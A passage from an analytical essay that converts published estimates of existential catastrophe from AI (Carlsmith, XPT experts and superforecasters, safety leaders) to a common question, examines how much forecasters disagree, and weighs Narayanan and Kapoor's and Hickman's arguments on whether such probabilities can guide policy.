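- Carlsmith's stopped at 2070 and covered one type of catastrophe.
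- Ord's covered only the next hundred years.
- The Oxford survey's covered only extinction by superintelligent AI.
- Those of Shah and Christiano each covered one kind of failure.

Each caveat describes a narrower question than Bensinger's, which had no deadline and counted any drastic loss of value. We would therefore expect the inclusion rule to produce lower figures, even from people who agreed with his respondents. Aird considered this explanation but doubted it could account for such a large gap, and said he was still confused.

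The comparison table that Hadshar published with the XPT forecasts includes the conversions discussed earlier, which produced the Future Fund's 5.8% and Carlsmith's 14%. Hadshar points out in footnotes that Ord used a broader endpoint and a later deadline than the XPT. The extinction row lists Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe by 2070, without adjustment, next to XPT forecasts for 2100. The table also makes no adjustment for causes, although Carlsmith, Ord and the Future Fund all excluded misuse of AI by the people who control it.

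Comparing ratios also avoids the need for conversion. Hadshar says that the superforecasters considered AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and nuclear weapons roughly ten times as likely as natural causes. She says Ord agrees with these ratios. Her table doesn't support the AI-to-nuclear ratio. The superforecasters' figure for AI by 2100 is only 5 times their nuclear figure, while Ord's is 100 times his (10% against 0.1%). Part of that difference may come from the endpoint, because AI is probably more likely than nuclear war to ruin humanity's future without killing everyone.

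Copying an estimate can introduce errors. Aird's database gives James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from unaligned AI as 0.05%, but Hadshar's table gives it as 0.0005%. Written as a fraction, 0.05% is 0.0005, so somebody probably added a percent sign without converting the fraction. This changes Fodor's estimate by a factor of 100, far more than any of the conversions below would.

Lists of p(doom) values rely most heavily on warnings. PauseAI's list, for example, shows a mean beside a median and labels the mean. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, plots everyone on one axis from 0 to 100%. It does not convert any of the estimates, and one note warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary. It also groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, and marks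 those who build or fund the systems. The grouping is more informative than the axis because two people can share a reason for optimism even if they answered different questions.

### Four estimates converted to one question

The target is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause by 2100. None of the four estimates in the table below exactly matches this definition.

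Carlsmith's 5% needs a later deadline and a wider set of causes. A constant hazard from 2070 to 2100 raises it to about 8%, which still covers only AI that seeks power. If AI can't cause an existential catastrophe in any other way, the converted figure stays at 8%. If takeover has the same share of the total as on Christiano's list, where it makes up 22 of 46 points, the figure becomes

7.9% × 46/22 ≈ 17%.

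The upper end seems more realistic. Wildeford assigns 14 of his 25.2 points to unaligned rogue AI, and the median respondent in the survey by Clarke and colleagues gave misalignment half of the total. Three quite different sources now put misalignment's share at around half.

The XPT figures already run to 2100, and the question didn't restrict how AI could cause extinction, so only the endpoint needs converting, from extinction to existential catastrophe. Extinction might make up anything from 25% to 100% of existential catastrophe. The lower share is Greenblatt's estimate of how often a takeover leads to extinction, and the higher one is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Dividing by these shares turns the experts' 3% into 3–12% and the superforecasters' 0.38% into 0.38–1.5%.

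The safety leaders' 25% includes catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI, and nobody asked them how large that part was. Ord attributes 10 of his total of about 17 percentage points to unaligned AI, or about 60%, which is a rough guide to AI's share. If AI's share of the leaders' risk is between 60% and 100%, their converted figure is 15–25%. This range assumes that everything they called disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which some of their comments contradict. It also assumes that they counted every other kind of permanent ruin, such as a dictatorship that uses AI.

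| Estimate | As published | On the common question | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5% | 8–17% | Constant hazard after 2070; takeover is 100% or 22/46 of the AI total |
| XPT experts | 3% | 3–12% | Extinction is 100% or 25% of existential catastrophe |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.38–1.5% | The same |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | 15–25% | AI accounts for 60% to 100% of the risk |

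The highest published figure is 66 times the lowest. After conversion, the ratio could be as small as 10, if the superforecasters' estimate is at the top of its range and the leaders' estimate is at the bottom of its range. It could still be 66, if extinction makes up all of existential catastrophe and the leaders had only AI in mind. Using the geometric midpoint of each range (the same factor above the lower end as below the upper end), the ratio is about 25.

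The other three estimates differ by a factor of about eight as published, but they could be very close on the common question. The experts could be at 12%, Carlsmith at 13% and the leaders at 15% without anyone changing their view of the risk. The superforecasters' estimate would still be lower under these assumptions, because the top of their range is half the bottom of the experts' range.

### The assumption that matters most

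Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Assumption | Range tried | Largest change to a figure | Ratio of highest to lowest, from 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction's share of existential catastrophe | 100% to 25% | 4 times | 16 |
| Takeover's share of AI catastrophe | 100% to 22/46 | 2.1 times | 66 |
| AI's share of the leaders' risk | 100% to 60% | 1.7 times | 39 |
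| Hazard after 2070 | None to constant | 1.6 times | 66 |

Extinction's share has the largest effect on both measures. Neither assumption about Carlsmith changes the overall ratio, because neither alone makes his figure the highest or the lowest.

The extinction share is also the assumption with the weakest support, and 25% isn't a firm minimum. Greenblatt's figure applies to takeovers, but 15 of Christiano's 46 points are for failures such as a permanent dystopia, in which people mostly survive. If a quarter of his takeovers and a quarter of his other mass deaths end in extinction, and none of the remaining failures do, extinction makes up (5.5 + 2.25)/46, or 17%, of the total. With that share, the experts' figure becomes 18% and the superforecasters' 2.3%.

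For the superforecasters' figure to reach even the leaders' 15%, they would have to think that only about 2.5% of existential catastrophes from AI, or 1 in 40, leave 5,000 or fewer people alive. The 2023 Good Judgment panel gives some reason to doubt that. Its superforecasters were asked directly about existential catastrophe and gave a median of 1% by 2070. Converted in the same way as Carlsmith's figure, that becomes 1.6–3.4% by 2100, a little above the XPT superforecasters' range and far below the leaders'. The two panels had different members, but superforecasters as a group seem unlikely to have expected a great many survivable catastrophes that the XPT question missed.

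Carlsmith's 2022 update affects the comparison as much as the wording of his question does. He raised his estimate from 5% to 10%, and converting the new figure gives about 16–33%, which moves his estimate from below the leaders' range to level with it or above it. The XPT medians also date from before ChatGPT, and we can't calculate what those forecasters would answer now.

Converting both XPT groups' extinction estimates to estimates of existential catastrophe could narrow or widen the gap between them. The experts' extinction estimate is eight times the superforecasters'. If the experts think every existential catastrophe ends in extinction and the superforecasters think a quarter do, the converted figures are 3% and 1.5%, a factor of two. With the shares reversed, they are 12% and 0.38%, a factor of 32. A narrower gap seems more likely, because the more worried groups also tended to think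 that a larger share of existential catastrophes would end in extinction.

### How far people disagree on one question

The best way to test how much definitions explain the spread in estimates is to compare different people's answers to the same question, such as the XPT's question on extinction from AI by 2100. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the individual answers as yearly rates. Converted back to the full period, the 5th percentile is just under one in a million and the 95th is 37%, about 400,000 times as high.

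These percentiles come from 163 people, including specialists in nuclear war and biology as well as AI experts and superforecasters. They leave out seven people who answered exactly zero. Including those seven would lower the 5th percentile to one of the smallest positive answers. Positive answers ranged from about one in 100 billion to about 92%, which one person gave.

Extreme answers can make any large group look deeply divided, so the middle half of the answers is a fairer measure of disagreement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the quartiles in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, a 48-fold difference within one group on one question. By comparison, all the conversions of the four estimates together reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest by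 a factor of less than seven. Among the superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1% and the lower was too close to zero to read off the published graph.

The 2023 collaboration also used a single definition and still got medians of 20% and 0.12%. So differing definitions explain a moderate part of the gaps between headline figures, and nearly all of the gap in some pairs, but not why forecasters' estimates span several orders of magnitude.

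The subject itself seems to explain part of the spread. For extinction through nuclear war, with the same threshold and deadline, the 95th percentile was about 5,600 times the 5th. The same ratio for AI was about 70 times larger. The most optimistic forecasters also put the two risks in the opposite order from everybody else. *Dispersion* notes that the 5th percentile for nuclear extinction is about seven times that for AI, whereas the median for AI is ten times that for nuclear war. Someone who thinks advanced AI won't arrive this century has a reason to give it almost no chance of causing extinction, and that reason doesn't apply to nuclear weapons because they already exist.

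Answers for nearer dates varied even more. The AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, while their forecasts for 2100, apart from two outliers, ranged from roughly one in a thousand to near-certainty. Part of the 2030 spread may be noise, because a person who thinks extinction by then is practically impossible might write 0.1%, 0.0001% or 0 without meaning anything very different.

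The groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People drawn to the subject may start with higher estimates, and one participant recalled that effort had faded by the time the two groups exchanged arguments. These facts might help explain why neither group changed the other's estimates much, as Karger and colleagues found.

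Experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities for an AI disaster far smaller than extinction. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Two probabilities above 50% can't differ by a factor of eight, so their ratio understates disagreement, but even the odds differ by a factor of only 1.4. These weren't the same people as in the XPT, but the superforecasters' slightly higher median suggests that the groups disagree about whether AI's harms can grow large enough to end humanity, not about whether AI is dangerous.

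### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any of these figures in public policy. Converting them to a common question wouldn't answer that objection, because the converted figures would still be guesses. They don't object to academic forecasting, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. But a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so to those who disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI in that way.

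They consider three ways to support a forecast. The first is a record of similar events, like the one insurers use for car accidents. Possible comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are little help in predicting whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, but no comparable model exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which we might still trust if it came from someone with a good forecasting record.

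Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that a good track record wouldn't show that a forecaster estimates tiny risks accurately. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two agree on 99% of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to come out reliably ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score, two common measures of accuracy. Somebody could therefore exaggerate tiny risks throughout a career and still have an excellent record. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has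 a reason to give a higher estimate.

The size of those numbers depends on the mix of questions. Among the events to which the second forecaster gives 1%, about half a percent will happen, and a few thousand such events would be enough to show that her forecasts are too high. Tournaments could include many more rare events than they do. But a record of forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to superintelligent AI, and that part of the objection is harder to answer.

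Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. They say policymakers who do use any of the figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The tournament's near-term results have since weakened the case for this, because the superforecasters did no better than the experts overall and worse on AI progress.

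Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everybody who takes a position on AI policy relies on some estimate. Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", but readers will attach very different numbers to that word. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

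Hickman uses an example to show why numerical estimates are useful. One person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of such an attack at 80%. When the attack happens, the first person raises her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the second moves only to 10.2%. The different updates show that the two had expected very different events in the years before any catastrophe.

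However, the first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, which is ten times that person's original total. Hickman calls the change tenfold, so she may have meant an increase to one in 100,000, which would make the figures consistent. The inconsistency somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if both people had said only "unlikely".

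Her other main example is less persuasive. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. This suggests that forecasters can predict wars a few weeks ahead, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters do well on geopolitical questions. They doubt forecasts of events that are unique, rare and decades away.

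A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good, and that a sensible policy should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks moving too fast is the greater danger could reasonably put the burden on the developers.

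*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best method, but it criticises researchers for repeating poorly produced figures when sounder ones exist. It recommends wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique. Better procedures can remove careless answers and misread questions, but the XPT was already one of the most careful exercises of its kind, and its participants' final estimates still differed widely.

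The remaining spread matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safety measure is justified only if the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century is above 2%. On the converted figures, Carlsmith, the XPT experts and the safety leaders would all support it and the XPT superforecasters would not, so narrowing the ranges further would not change anyone's answer. If the threshold is 1% instead, it falls within the superforecasters' range of 0.38–1.5%. Their answer then depends on how many existential catastrophes they expect people to survive, so it would be worth asking them.

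Even with an agreed probability, a government wouldn't know what a particular law would achieve. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that estimating the law's effect requires a baseline without it. For an asteroid, the baseline is that nobody tries to deflect it, but for AI it is hard to define for the same reason as Christiano's "no effort" condition, since companies want controllable products anyway.
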